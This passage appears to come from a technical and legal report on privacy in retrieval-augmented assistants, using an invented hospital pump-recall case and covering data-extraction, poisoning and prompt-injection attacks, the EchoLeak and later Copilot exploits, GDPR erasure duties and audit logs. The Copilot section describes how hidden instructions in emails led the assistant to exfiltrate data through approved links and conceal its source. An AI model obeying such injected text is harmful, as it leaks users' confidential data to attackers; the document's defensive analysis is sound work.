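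Azzopardi is right about the cause and Bargury about the danger. Neither gives figures for how often assistants have exposed such files, and both run companies that benefit from the concern. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential data, but the survey did not measure actual leaks.

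Permissions that were tolerable when files were hard to find therefore need a review before an assistant can search them. A hospital can start by leaving unreviewed sites out of the index. It can then log in with an ordinary nurse's account, ask about injuries, salaries and planned dismissals, and correct the permissions on whatever turns up.

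## Attacks that extract or corrupt the collection's contents

Permission rules control what a user learns by asking honest questions. An attacker may instead question the assistant until its answers reproduce the files, steal the index, or add a document to the collection. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and divided the risks into leaks and attacks. Text can leak from the stored documents, the embeddings, the retrieved passages, the answer and the user's own question. Attacks are deliberate ways to cause a leak or make the system malfunction. Five attacks matter most for a confidential collection.

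| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Permission to ask questions | The content of passages | Share of the collection recovered |
| Membership inference | Questions, and a document to test for | Whether the document is in the collection | Correct detections and false alarms |
| Embedding recovery | A copy of the embeddings | An approximation of the text | Overlap with the original text |
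| Poisoning | A way to add a document | Wrong answers or refusals | Share of targeted answers that change |
| Prompt injection | A way to add text the model will read | Some control over the model's output | Whether the model carries out the instruction |

Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. In 42 of them, the attacker plants content before the search, and in 16 the attacker extracts private content.

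### Drawing out passages by questioning

An extraction attack can target one known record or try to recover as much of an unknown collection as possible. The crudest method is to ask the model to repeat its context. Xu and colleagues also describe subtler attacks, such as IKEA, which collects facts without openly asking the model to break its rules, and RAGCrawler, which follows connections between documents to choose its next questions. Blocking long word-for-word copies doesn't stop such attacks, because the model can paraphrase the same facts.

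If the permission filter works, attackers can extract only what their account gives them access to. Extraction is still a threat if users are allowed to ask about documents but not copy them in bulk, or if someone takes over a nurse's account.

A simple model shows how quickly a collection could leak. If each question brings up *k* random passages from a collection of *N*, the expected share exposed after *m* questions is

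1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

If each question returned five random passages from a collection of 10,000, 2,000 questions would expose about 63% of the collection and 6,000 would expose about 95%. Real searches return popular passages repeatedly, which slows an attacker who doesn't try to avoid repeats. An attacker who never retrieved the same passage twice would need only 2,000 questions to see the whole collection. Asking that many would take 100 days at 20 questions a day, but a program could do it in an afternoon.

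To slow bulk copying of its records, a hospital can limit the number of questions per account, but the limit also obstructs an investigator working on a long case. It does little against someone who wants one particular record and may need only one question. Citations show attackers which passages they have yet to copy. Hiding citations would slow the copying a little, but honest readers could no longer check the answers.

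### Testing whether a document is in the collection

Membership inference reveals whether a particular document is in the collection, even if the attacker never sees its text. Anyone who found out that P3 exists would know that the hospital had a record of an injury. The methods that Xu and colleagues list include comparing the suspected document with the system's output and asking questions whose answers depend on the document being in the collection.

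A manufacturer's lawyer who has an internal memo could test whether the hospital has a copy by asking ten questions about details that appear only in the memo. Nine correct answers would strongly suggest that the hospital has it, while ten refusals would suggest that it does not.

Researchers report the share of present documents that a test detects and the share of absent ones it wrongly flags. The value of a positive result also depends on how likely the document was to be in the collection in the first place. For example, if a test detects 60% of present documents and wrongly flags 1% of absent ones, 87% of its positive results are correct when one in ten candidate documents is in the collection, but only about 6% are correct when one in a thousand is. The test is therefore much more useful for confirming a well-founded suspicion than for checking documents the attacker has little reason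 to think are there.

Strict faithfulness makes this attack easier, because an attacker can more easily infer what the collection contains when the model answers only from its documents and otherwise declines. Letting the model fill gaps from parametric memory makes this harder to infer, but it also makes the answers less reliable. Non-interference avoids the problem for restricted files, because P3 then has no effect on the nurse's answers, but it does not protect documents that the attacker's account is allowed to search.

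One defence that Bodea and colleagues list is rewording the question before the search. This can remove the unusual details that the test relies on, but it can also remove details that an honest user needs, such as a pump's serial number.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who has copied the embeddings can try to reconstruct the passages. One approach is to train a model on pairs of texts and embeddings to turn embeddings back into text. Another is to guess a text, compute its embedding with the same model the hospital uses, and revise the guess until its embedding is close to the copied one. If the attacker already suspects that P3 concerns an injured patient, trying the name of every patient on the ward in the guessed text may be enough to find the most likely patient.

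A thief doesn't need to recover text from embeddings if they also get the passages, which many databases store next to the embeddings. The attack therefore matters mainly when a hospital keeps its text in-house and sends only the embeddings to an outside search company. Bodea and colleagues found several papers that proposed ways to protect embeddings, but none on protecting the text stored with them.

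Ordinary encryption protects data on a stolen disk or backup, but not from someone who controls the running search program, because the program has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Special forms of encryption allow calculations on encrypted numbers but are much slower. Transforming the embeddings in a secret way allows a fast search, but Nouyep and colleagues showed that an attacker can largely undo the transformation.

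The hospital could also add random noise to the embeddings, which makes the search less accurate. Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.82 to the question and a misleading one has 0.79. If the noise shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the misleading passage ranks first about a third of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it ranks first in fewer than 2% of searches, but the weaker noise gives less protection.

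Bodea and colleagues scored the maturity of proposed defences on a relative scale from 0 to 1, taking reproducibility into account. For protecting stored data, encryption scored 0.22 and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise, scored 0.27.

### Planting false documents

In a poisoning attack, someone adds content to the collection so that the search finds it and the answer changes. The content might arrive by email, through a shared folder or in a supplier's manual. Xu and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG, in which each planted passage has to match the question and also steer the model to a chosen answer. Other attacks are meant to make the system refuse to answer.

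An attacker can corrupt a collection without writing anything false. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, attacked a system that answers questions about pictures using a collection of 481,782 captioned images. They altered the pixels of images unrelated to a question so that the search would rank them highly. The system then wrote its own captions for these images. They also tried to keep the captions accurate so that the new records would look harmless.

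Ju and colleagues planted three images in the collection for each of 1,000 questions, and the search returned three records per question. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the average success rate was 77.6%. Of the successful attacks, 84.4% still worked after the researchers reworded the question. A harder version added only 75 images, with each set of three targeting a whole category of questions, and its average success rate was 51.6%.

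These attackers could see inside the search program's image model and the captioning model, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial system. The models that wrote the answers were also fairly small. Still, the experiment shows that checking each new record for accuracy does not protect the search. In one example, the system had correctly identified a grape species, but it answered "Unknown" after the planted images displaced the evidence. Declining to answer is faithful when the context lacks the answer, so an attacker can stop a system from answering without making it unfaithful.

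A forged document can do more damage. Someone could add P6, a false "corrected record" stating that the pump recall notice went out on 28 February, the deadline. If the search returns P6 but misses P2, an investigator's assistant may report that date and cite P6.

| Check on the claim "The notice went out on 28 February", citing P6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the context support the claim? | Yes |
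| Does the cited passage support it? | Yes |
| Did the cited passage influence it? | Yes, the date disappears without P6 |
| Does an exact quotation appear in the source? | Yes |
| Is it true? | No |

The claim passes every test of faithfulness and citation described so far because these tests compare the answer with the documents, and here the document is false. A perfect detector would approve the claim, as would a careful reader who opened P6. Retrieving P2 as well would expose a conflict but might not settle it, since a document labelled as a correction normally overrides an earlier one.

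The hospital therefore has to check documents before indexing them. A provenance check establishes where a document came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. The hospital could accept recall notices only from the safety office's account, require a digital signature, and keep every earlier version. These measures take staff time and may delay urgent documents, which is a serious drawback when the rule allows only 24 hours. The check also can't catch a false document sent by an authorised employee or from a hijacked account. Only four of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed focus on protecting the collection at this stage.

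Many other defences look for text that seems out of place. Some measure perplexity, which is how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. Xu and colleagues point out that such filters have difficulty detecting newer attacks, which use fluent text that fits the collection. A stricter filter would catch more of this text but would also reject more genuine documents, such as hurried incident reports full of abbreviations.

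Another option is to answer from each passage separately and then combine the results, so that one forged passage cannot decide the answer alone. This works best if several genuine documents state the same fact. It would work poorly for claim (e), which depends on three passages together.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works by getting the model to treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction. The model receives the whole prompt as one stretch of text and has to work out which parts are instructions to it. This is difficult because legitimate documents can also contain instructions, as P1 does when it tells staff what they must do.

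A permission filter doesn't prevent this attack. An investigator is allowed to read both P3 and an email from outside the hospital. If both are in the context, instructions in the email could make the model put the injured patient's name into a web address. The name would then reach the email's sender, who never had access to any hospital file.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The programmer Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, writes that such theft is possible when a system has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. An assistant that searches company email meets the first two conditions by design.

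### Four disclosures about Microsoft Copilot

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed four sets of flaws that could have leaked data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant to an attacker, unlike the February 2026 error with confidential labels.

| Name | Disclosed | What it could expose | Known use by real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Anything in Copilot's context | None, according to Microsoft |
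| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Sign-in codes, emails and meeting details | No reports |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Sensitive data available to Copilot | Not known |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Confidential work data | None known to the discoverers |

Microsoft has patched all four. Ravia's team at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, which required only sending the victim an email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the search could bring the email into the context, and Copilot would follow the instructions in it. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email covering many topics, so that at least one passage would match the question.

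EchoLeak got past several safeguards. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email because it was worded as if for a human reader. A second filter removed outside links but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward a request to another server. The email could also instruct Copilot never to mention it, which would keep the text that caused the leak out of Copilot's list of sources. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

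*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), from the security company Varonis, describes how an attacker could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to steal sign-in codes, emails and meeting details after the victim clicked a single link. The link itself contained the instructions for Copilot, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. Copilot then searched files the victim was allowed to read and added what it found to an outgoing request. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection. ThaiCERT notes that Microsoft had fixed it and that there were no reports of active exploitation.

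Varonis also found CoSnitch, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes as a combination of malicious links and false entries in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers. A planted memory is especially troublesome because it can affect later conversations.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more attacks that begin with an email and need no click, found by the EchoLeak team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the attacks sent data out. One used the address of an image, another used a link inside a file that Copilot had created, and the third used code that Copilot ran in a supposedly isolated environment. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft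 fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Microsoft fixed the image flaw last, at least 87 days after Cato reported it.

The lack of known attacks doesn't prove that nobody used these flaws. With EchoLeak, a victim might have seen a normal answer with no sign of the email. Microsoft runs the servers and can look for traces that users can't see. The discoverers also have an interest in the subject, since Ravia's article ends by recommending their company's protective software. However, Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws were real.

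### Separating instructions from data and closing the exits

A system can mark where retrieved text begins and ends, and developers can train the model to ignore instructions inside that text. This helps, but users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the directions on a form they ask it to fill in. All the prompt injection defences that Bodea and colleagues found had the lowest maturity score, zero, though their search for papers ended in July 2025.

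A separate filter can remove suspicious documents before the model reads them. But when attacks are rare, such a filter, like any detector, can remove many more genuine documents than malicious ones. If a hospital receives 10,000 emails a day, one of them malicious, a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary emails will withhold about 50 genuine ones for each attack it catches. The assistant's answers could then be incomplete without anyone noticing.

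Blocking the routes by which data could leave protects it even if the model follows a hostile instruction. The hospital could stop the assistant from loading outside images, writing web addresses or running code with network access. Users would lose links to outside pages and some useful features. Citations to internal files could still work if ordinary software, rather than the model, built each link from the passage's number.

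The Copilot flaws show how hard it is to find every route by which data can leave. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service, and ReLeak used file creation and code execution. The hospital could instead avoid putting outside emails and restricted files in the same context. But the manufacturer's warning about the pump may have come by email, so an investigator could need both together.

### Differential privacy

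Differential privacy limits how much any one document can change the probability of an answer. Let D and D′ be two collections that differ by one document. A system is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, every question *q* and every possible answer *a*,

P(a | q, D) ≤ e^ε · P(a | q, D′)

The same limit applies whether a document is added or removed. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 0, no document can make any difference. Non-interference imposes this strictest limit, but only for documents a particular user may not read.

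In the earlier example, a model without P3 guessed the date 27 February in 1% of runs, and adding P3 raised this to 90%. Differential privacy would cap the increase:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible probability of "27 February" with P3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| 4.5 | 90.0 | 90.0% |

At ε = 0.5, a user who sees the date learns very little about whether P3 exists, but at ε = 4.5 the guarantee allows the whole leak.

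The usual way to achieve the guarantee is to add random noise. If a hospital counts the patients harmed by pumps, and each document can change the count by at most one, the noise has an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published count is off by two on average. An error that size hardly matters for a count of 400, but it makes a count of one useless.

Repeated questions weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 have a combined limit of 5, which is more than enough to reveal the date in the table. The hospital therefore has to cap the total ε and stop answering from the protected documents once users reach the cap.

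The privacy guarantee has to cover the whole path from the collection to the answer. Noise in the embeddings can limit what someone learns from them, but if the search still finds P3 and pastes its text into the prompt, the answer can reveal all of that text.

The same limit would weaken poisoning, but it would weaken genuine corrections just as much. With ε = 0.5, adding the forged P6 could raise the probability of the false date from 1% to at most 1.65%.

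### Why differential privacy conflicts with citation

A citation is faithful only if the cited passage helped cause the claim, but differential privacy limits how much any passage can influence a claim. Attribution by removal can measure this conflict because, under differential privacy, removing one passage lowers a claim's log-probability by at most ε. In the earlier example, removing P2 lowered the log-probability of "4 March" by 3.81, which would be impossible in a system with ε = 1.

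The conflict is even stronger for citations. A properly built system has zero probability of citing P3 when P3 is not in the collection. Multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so the system can never cite P3 when it is present either, however large ε is.

A looser version of the definition adds an allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side and applies the limit to whole sets of answers. The probability of citing P3 could then be at most δ. Designers normally choose a tiny value. With δ = 0.000001, the system could cite P3 in no more than one answer in a million.

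Adding the citation afterwards doesn't avoid the problem. If the system wrote a private answer and then ran an ordinary search for a supporting passage, a link to P3 would still reveal that P3 exists. The citation would also be a post-rationalization.

Facts that appear in many documents are easier to accommodate. If 50 documents state the 24-hour rule and ε = 0.1, removing one can change the rule's log-probability by at most 0.1, but removing all 50 can change it by up to 5. The system can therefore learn the rule from the group and state it confidently. It still can't cite any one of the 50 documents, so the reader has to trust the answer or find the rule independently.

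The hospital can reduce the conflict by choosing which documents to protect. It could apply differential privacy only to patient records and exclude P1 and P2, which all staff may read. The assistant could then cite P1 for the 24-hour rule and P2 for the date of the notice. It could also give noisy statistics about injuries across thousands of patients, without citations.

This would not help with the date of the manufacturer's warning, which only P3 contains. With a small ε the assistant can hardly ever give the date, and with a large one P3 has almost no protection. For a fact like this, the hospital has to decide who may know it and then either show those people the evidence or release a redacted extract.

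## Legal and organisational rules for the indexed documents

Before the hospital indexes P3, it must determine who is responsible for the file, what staff may use it for and when it must be deleted. P3 names a patient and records an injury, so it contains health data. This section assumes the hospital is in Germany, where Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. Splitting a file into passages, computing embeddings and pasting text into a prompt all count as processing. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for indexing P3 as well as one for holding the file.

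### What to decide before indexing

| Decision | Possible entry for P3 | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the safety office | Nobody corrects or removes the file |
| Purpose | Investigating device incidents | Staff use it for something else |
| Legal basis | Duty to report incidents; exception for device safety | The indexing is unlawful |
| Sensitivity label | Health data, investigators only | The permission filter lets it through |
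| Current version | Version 2, replaces version 1 | The assistant quotes the old version |
| Retention period | In the index until the case closes, in the archive for ten years | Copies stay searchable for no reason |
| Outside companies | Cloud host, supplier of the embedding model | Deletion misses their copies |

Processing health data requires both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. One exception covers processing under laws that protect the safety of medical devices. It could justify searching P3 to find out why the patient was harmed, but not every other search that an assistant makes possible.

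The Datenschutzkonferenz tells organisations to check whether computing embeddings still serves the purpose for which they collected the data. Whoever wrote P3 may never have intended it to be searched by meaning. If the purpose is new, the GDPR generally requires the hospital to weigh how closely it relates to the original one, how sensitive the data is, and how the patient could be affected. An investigator looking for the cause of the injury stays within the original purpose, but a personnel manager asking which nurses appear most often in incident reports does not.

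The archive and the index need separate rules. The hospital may have to keep P4, the outdated draft, as evidence of how staff prepared the recall notice, but the assistant does not need to quote it. Removing P4 from the index prevents the assistant from quoting it and leaves the record in the archive.

An outside company's role depends mainly on who decides what happens to the data. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) is revised guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf under a contract. A cloud host that only stores the hospital's index is a processor. If it used P3 to improve its own products, it would become a controller because it would be processing the data for its own purpose.

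According to BayLfD, an organisation that runs a RAG system, such as a hospital, can itself control or influence the accuracy, security and deletion of the connected documents. But it may need help from the suppliers of the language model and the embedding model to inform people and respect their rights, and it should secure that help by contract.

### When the patient asks for erasure

If the patient named in P3 asks the hospital to erase the file, the hospital may be entitled, or even obliged, to keep the original. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for legal duties, public health and legal claims, and German law requires doctors to keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends. But the exceptions apply only as far as the processing is necessary, and a duty to archive P3 does not make it necessary for an assistant to search it. The patient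 therefore has a good argument for having the copies removed from the RAG system, even if the hospital keeps the original.

| Place | What may survive | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passages and keyword index | The text of P3 | Delete every entry that came from the file |
| Embeddings | Numbers that reveal something about the text | Delete them with the passages |
| Caches | Answers that used P3 | Clear those answers |
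| Generated summaries | The patient's name in a weekly safety report | Delete the report or rewrite it without P3 |
| Conversation histories | Passages and answers from earlier questions | Remove them, including from the assistant's memory |
| Logs | Questions, passages and answers | Delete or redact them, unless a law requires them |
| Test sets | Answers that investigators labelled to test a detector | Remove or anonymise them |
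| Backups | Older copies of everything above | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion after any restoration |
| Outside companies | Their own caches, logs and backups | Instruct them to delete and ask for confirmation |

The first two are easy because, as the Datenschutzkonferenz points out, an organisation's ordinary deletion schedule can cover them. Summaries are harder because a report that mentions "the patient in bed 12" may contain no name or file number, so a search for P3 would miss it. The hospital can find such a report only if the system recorded the report's sources when writing it.

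BLM's *Datenschutzrechtliche Anforderungen an den Einsatz von KI*, a leaflet from Bavaria's media regulator, explains that filtering a model's output does not erase data under Article 17, because the model can still use the data. For the same reason, it is not enough to block the patient's name in answers, or to hide P3 with a filter but leave its passages in the index.

Backups can outlast logs by months. Suppose the system keeps logs for 30 days and each nightly backup for 90 days. If someone asks about P3 just before the hospital deletes P3's passages, the question and answer stay in the log for another 30 days. The last backup of that log is kept for 90 more, so the final copy disappears after about 120 days. Deleting the log entry immediately shortens this to about 90 days. The GDPR normally gives the hospital one month to tell the patient what it has done, so waiting for copies to expire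 is a poor plan.

### When the patient asks for a correction

Suppose the patient says the injury happened on 1 March, not 2 March. While the hospital checks the date, Article 18 lets the patient demand that it store the data but, with a few exceptions, not use it. The simplest way to comply is to remove P3 from the search until the date is settled.

If the patient is right, the hospital has to correct the file, compute new embeddings and delete the old passages. Otherwise the index would contain two conflicting versions of P3, like P2 and P4. German law requires the original entry in a treatment record to remain recognisable after a correction, so a German hospital has to keep both versions in the archive but only the new one in the index. The hospital must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the wrong date, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

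Sometimes the error is in an answer, not in any file. The EDPS gives an invented example in which a personnel chatbot makes false statements about someone's employment history. The institution finds no error in its databases and at first says it can't correct anything. When the person sends a chat transcript, the institution accepts the request and adds an instruction that stops the chatbot from repeating the false statements. This corrects the output, but by BLM's reasoning it would not erase anything the model had learned. RAG makes the source of such an error easier to find if the hospital can still see which passages the model received.

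### The German guidance in detail

The Datenschutzkonferenz assumes in its guidance that one organisation runs the whole system on its own computers. The guidance therefore does not cover everything that a hospital using a cloud service has to resolve.

The authorities see the ability to update or delete faulty documents as an advantage for accuracy, but only if someone does so. They expect the organisation to check regularly that its documents are complete and up to date. It should also remove or anonymise personal data the system doesn't need, and choose an embedding model trained on German if the documents are in German. The authorities are sceptical about adding a web search, because the organisation would have to establish that the outside data is lawful to use, suitable and correct, and web search results usually don't meet those conditions.

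For purpose limitation, the authorities want staff to have a separate role for each purpose and to be in the right role before they ask a question. An organisation may need to split documents so that each part serves one purpose. The authorities also warn of a risk that no permission filter removes. When P3 enters the prompt, the model could combine the patient's name with something it learned about the same person in training. This could breach purpose limitation even if the answer doesn't reveal it.

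The authorities accept that a RAG system may process health data and criminal records if it meets the legal requirements, because the data stays in a database with access rights and is not stored permanently in the model. This permission no longer applies if the organisation trains the model on the same data.

The authorities make weaker claims about transparency, because a record of the retrieved passages shows what the model received but not how it produced the answer. They also advise against using documents from unknown sources, partly because the organisation has to inform people about the use of their data.

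People keep their rights of access, correction and erasure over the question, the answer, the documents and the database. The authorities think an organisation can usually honour these rights there, but largely cannot do so in the model itself.

### Why RAG does not cure unlawful training

If a supplier trained its model on patients' forum posts without a legal basis, connecting that model to the hospital's files does not make the training lawful. It also leaves the model itself unchanged, so the model may still reproduce what the patients wrote.

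Whether the hospital may use an unlawfully trained model is a separate question, and RAG can affect the answer. The authorities refer to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which sets high requirements for such use. RAG can reduce the risk of false statements about people, and it may allow the hospital to use a smaller model that has memorised less personal data. The guidance therefore accepts RAG as one of several possible safeguards, depending on the case. In the accompanying press release, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) writes that RAG can be part of an answer to unlawfully trained systems.

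*LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, draws a more favourable conclusion. It argues that more accurate answers with identifiable sources can help an organisation justify using personal data on the legal basis of "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the organisation's interest against the interests of the people affected.

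This argument is of little help for P3. Article 9 contains no general exception for legitimate interests, so processing health data still requires one of its specific exceptions, even if the processing improves the answers. Public authorities also can't rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks. The argument works better for ordinary personal data in a private company, such as the names of employees who wrote its manuals.

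### Other European guidance

| | Datenschutzkonferenz | EDPS | EDPB expert report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Joint guidance of the German authorities | Guidance from the EU institutions' supervisor | Expert's view, not the EDPB's official position |
| Written for | Companies and public bodies | EU institutions | Developers and users of language models |
| Coverage of RAG | The whole document | One recommendation | A description and three risks |

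The expert report *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) covers the surrounding technical systems more fully than the German guidance does. It lists three risks for RAG: insecure logs and caches, outside search services that keep users' questions, and personal data in the documents that the model may retrieve. The German guidance says little about the first two, perhaps because it assumes that everything runs in-house.

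The EDPS asks institutions to test whether a RAG system leaks personal data from its documents. More broadly, it advises them to define a separate purpose for each stage of a system's life and to verify that the supplier did not develop the model unlawfully. When someone makes a request about their data, the institution should establish whether the request concerns training data, later training data, a user's input or an output. An indexed file such as P3 does not clearly belong to any of these categories. The German guidance is more useful because it names the documents and the database separately.

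The EDPS also says that an institution that erases someone's data from a training set need not alter every model built on it, unless a model itself contains the data or someone could use it to infer the data. The institution may then have to retrain that model. Removing P3 from an index does not require retraining if nobody trained a model on the file.

The most detailed addition in 2026 was *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung* (Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues, 2026), Bavaria's guidance for AI projects in public administration, which has a passage on RAG. According to the BayLfD note that summarises the guidance, public bodies should examine each source for personal data before connecting it, and their risk assessment has to cover the embedding model as well as the language model.

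### Professional secrecy

Data protection law protects patients no matter who holds their files. Doctors and lawyers have additional duties of secrecy. In Germany, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority commits a crime. The law allows doctors to involve outside technicians where their work requires it, but the doctor must make sure the technicians are also bound to secrecy. A general data-processing contract that does not mention this duty may therefore be insufficient.

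The US health privacy rules, issued under a 1996 law called HIPAA, let a hospital give patient data to an outside company under a special contract. For most purposes other than treatment, staff may use only the minimum data necessary, which is an argument against loading a whole record to answer a question about one date. Patients can ask for corrections, but they have no general right to have their data erased.

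HIPAA also shows why removing a name may not make a document anonymous. One of its two methods of de-identification requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including every date directly related to the patient except the year. The date of the injury in P3, 2 March, would have to be removed, but the date of the manufacturer's warning could stay because it relates to the pump. A redacted extract containing only the warning date would therefore meet the requirement on dates.

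The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which advises lawyers but does not bind courts, concentrates on tools that learn from what users enter. Under the opinion, a lawyer must get a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion warns that even a tool used only within one firm could reveal one client's information to colleagues who must not see it. A RAG system with a fixed model does not learn from the files, but a shared index can cause the same leak if the permission filter fails.

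### Privilege after the Heppner ruling

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform were not privileged. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Bradley Heppner had used the public version of Anthropic's Claude to produce 31 documents, partly from information his lawyers had given him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) quotes one of the court's reasons, that "Claude is not an attorney".

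Two other reasons matter more for organisations. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court found that using a public platform removed any expectation of confidentiality. The documents also did not qualify as work product, a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects some commentators' conclusion that using AI automatically destroys privilege, because the court applied ordinary principles that do not depend on the technology. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat AI use differently if the tool is a company's confidential one or if a lawyer directed the use. It also lists *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected work product made with AI.

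Suppose the hospital's lawyer writes a memo about its liability for the late recall notice. Indexing the memo in a closed system, for the few people working on the case, seems compatible with keeping it confidential. A conversation with the assistant about the memo has a weaker claim to privilege, especially if an investigator starts it without the lawyer asking them to. Pasting the memo into a public chatbot would resemble what Heppner did. The hospital should let its lawyers decide who may question the assistant about such files.

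Courts have also begun to set conditions for confidential material that parties exchange in a lawsuit. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that allows such material in an AI tool only if a contract forbids the provider to train on it. The ruling also requires a right to have the data deleted. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that another court banned "open-loop" tools for all such material in one case and required secure, closed ones. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells legal document software and benefits from such rules. A hospital can still use both decisions to check a supplier's contract.

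A lawsuit can also limit deletion. In the US, a party that expects litigation has to preserve relevant evidence, which may include the prompts people gave an AI tool. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling about prompts that an expert witness's team used to choose documents for her to review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but the team had not kept a complete record of them. If the injured patient sued a US hospital, the hospital would have to suspend automatic deletion of anything relevant to the case.

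### Whether RAG helps or harms data protection

Supporters of RAG argue that an organisation can correct and delete documents but can't do the same with a model's weights. Critics answer that RAG gives old files new uses. Both are right, because they compare RAG with different alternatives.

RAG is clearly better for the patient than training a model on P3, but most hospitals that introduce an assistant never planned to train a model. For them, the fairer comparison is with leaving P3 in an investigator's folder. RAG creates more copies of the file than this and makes it easier to use for other purposes.

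The new uses can look harmless. In a note on AI research assistants, BayLfD gives the example of asking a system to find every mention of an EU recycling strategy in internal emails and list the sender, date and subject. If the request named an employee instead of the strategy, it would produce a file on that person from messages that colleagues wrote for other reasons. The asker may be allowed to read every one of those messages, in which case a permission filter would not block the request.

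Separate roles for each purpose help only if people choose them honestly. An investigator who also sits on a promotions panel could select the investigation role and ask about a candidate. A separate index for each investigation is safer because each search covers fewer documents, although staff may then miss patterns across incidents.

For the pump recall, the hospital can put P1 and P2 in the general index, where easy correction is a benefit and the risk to individuals is small. P3 belongs in an index used only for that investigation. The hospital deletes this index when the case closes, but keeps the original of P3 in the archive for as long as the law requires.

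## Audit trails: reconstructing how an answer was made

Suppose the injured patient's lawyer asks, six months later, how a nurse came to know the date of the manufacturer's warning. To find out, the hospital needs an audit trail, the stored record from which someone can reconstruct how the system produced an answer and who received it. The hospital may have to settle three separate questions:

- **Who learned what?** This takes the user's identity, her permissions at that moment, her query, and the answer.
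- **How did the answer come about?** This takes the index version, the passages retrieved and rejected, the full prompt, the model version and settings, and any detector verdicts.
- **Has anyone altered the record?** None of those fields can show this. The entries need a mathematical link to each other, and someone outside the hospital's control has to hold a copy of the latest link.

The log has to store the nurse's permissions as they were when she asked her question. If she joined the investigation team in April, an auditor who checked her current permissions would wrongly conclude that she could read P3 in March.

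### The entry for the nurse's answer

In this invented entry, each field exposes something that the others do not.

| Field | Entry | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| User and permissions | Nurse 4417, group "all staff", 12 March, 09:14 | She had no right to the date in claim (c) |
| Query | "Did we handle the pump recall on time?" | She did not ask for restricted details |
| Index version | Night of 11 March | P4, the outdated draft, was still searchable |
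| Passages retrieved | P1 and P2, with version numbers | No passage supports claims (c), (d) or (e) |
| Passages rejected | P3 (no permission), P4 (ranked too low) | The permission filter worked |
| Prompt | Instructions, question, P1, P2, and a saved summary of an investigator's conversation | The date from P3 was in the summary |
| Model version | Supplier's release of 10 March, temperature 0.7 | The model had changed two days earlier |
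| Answer | Claims (a) to (e) with citations | Claim (c) cites P2, which does not give that date |
| Detector verdicts | (a) and (b) supported; (c), (d) and (e) baseless | The system delivered an answer its detector had flagged |

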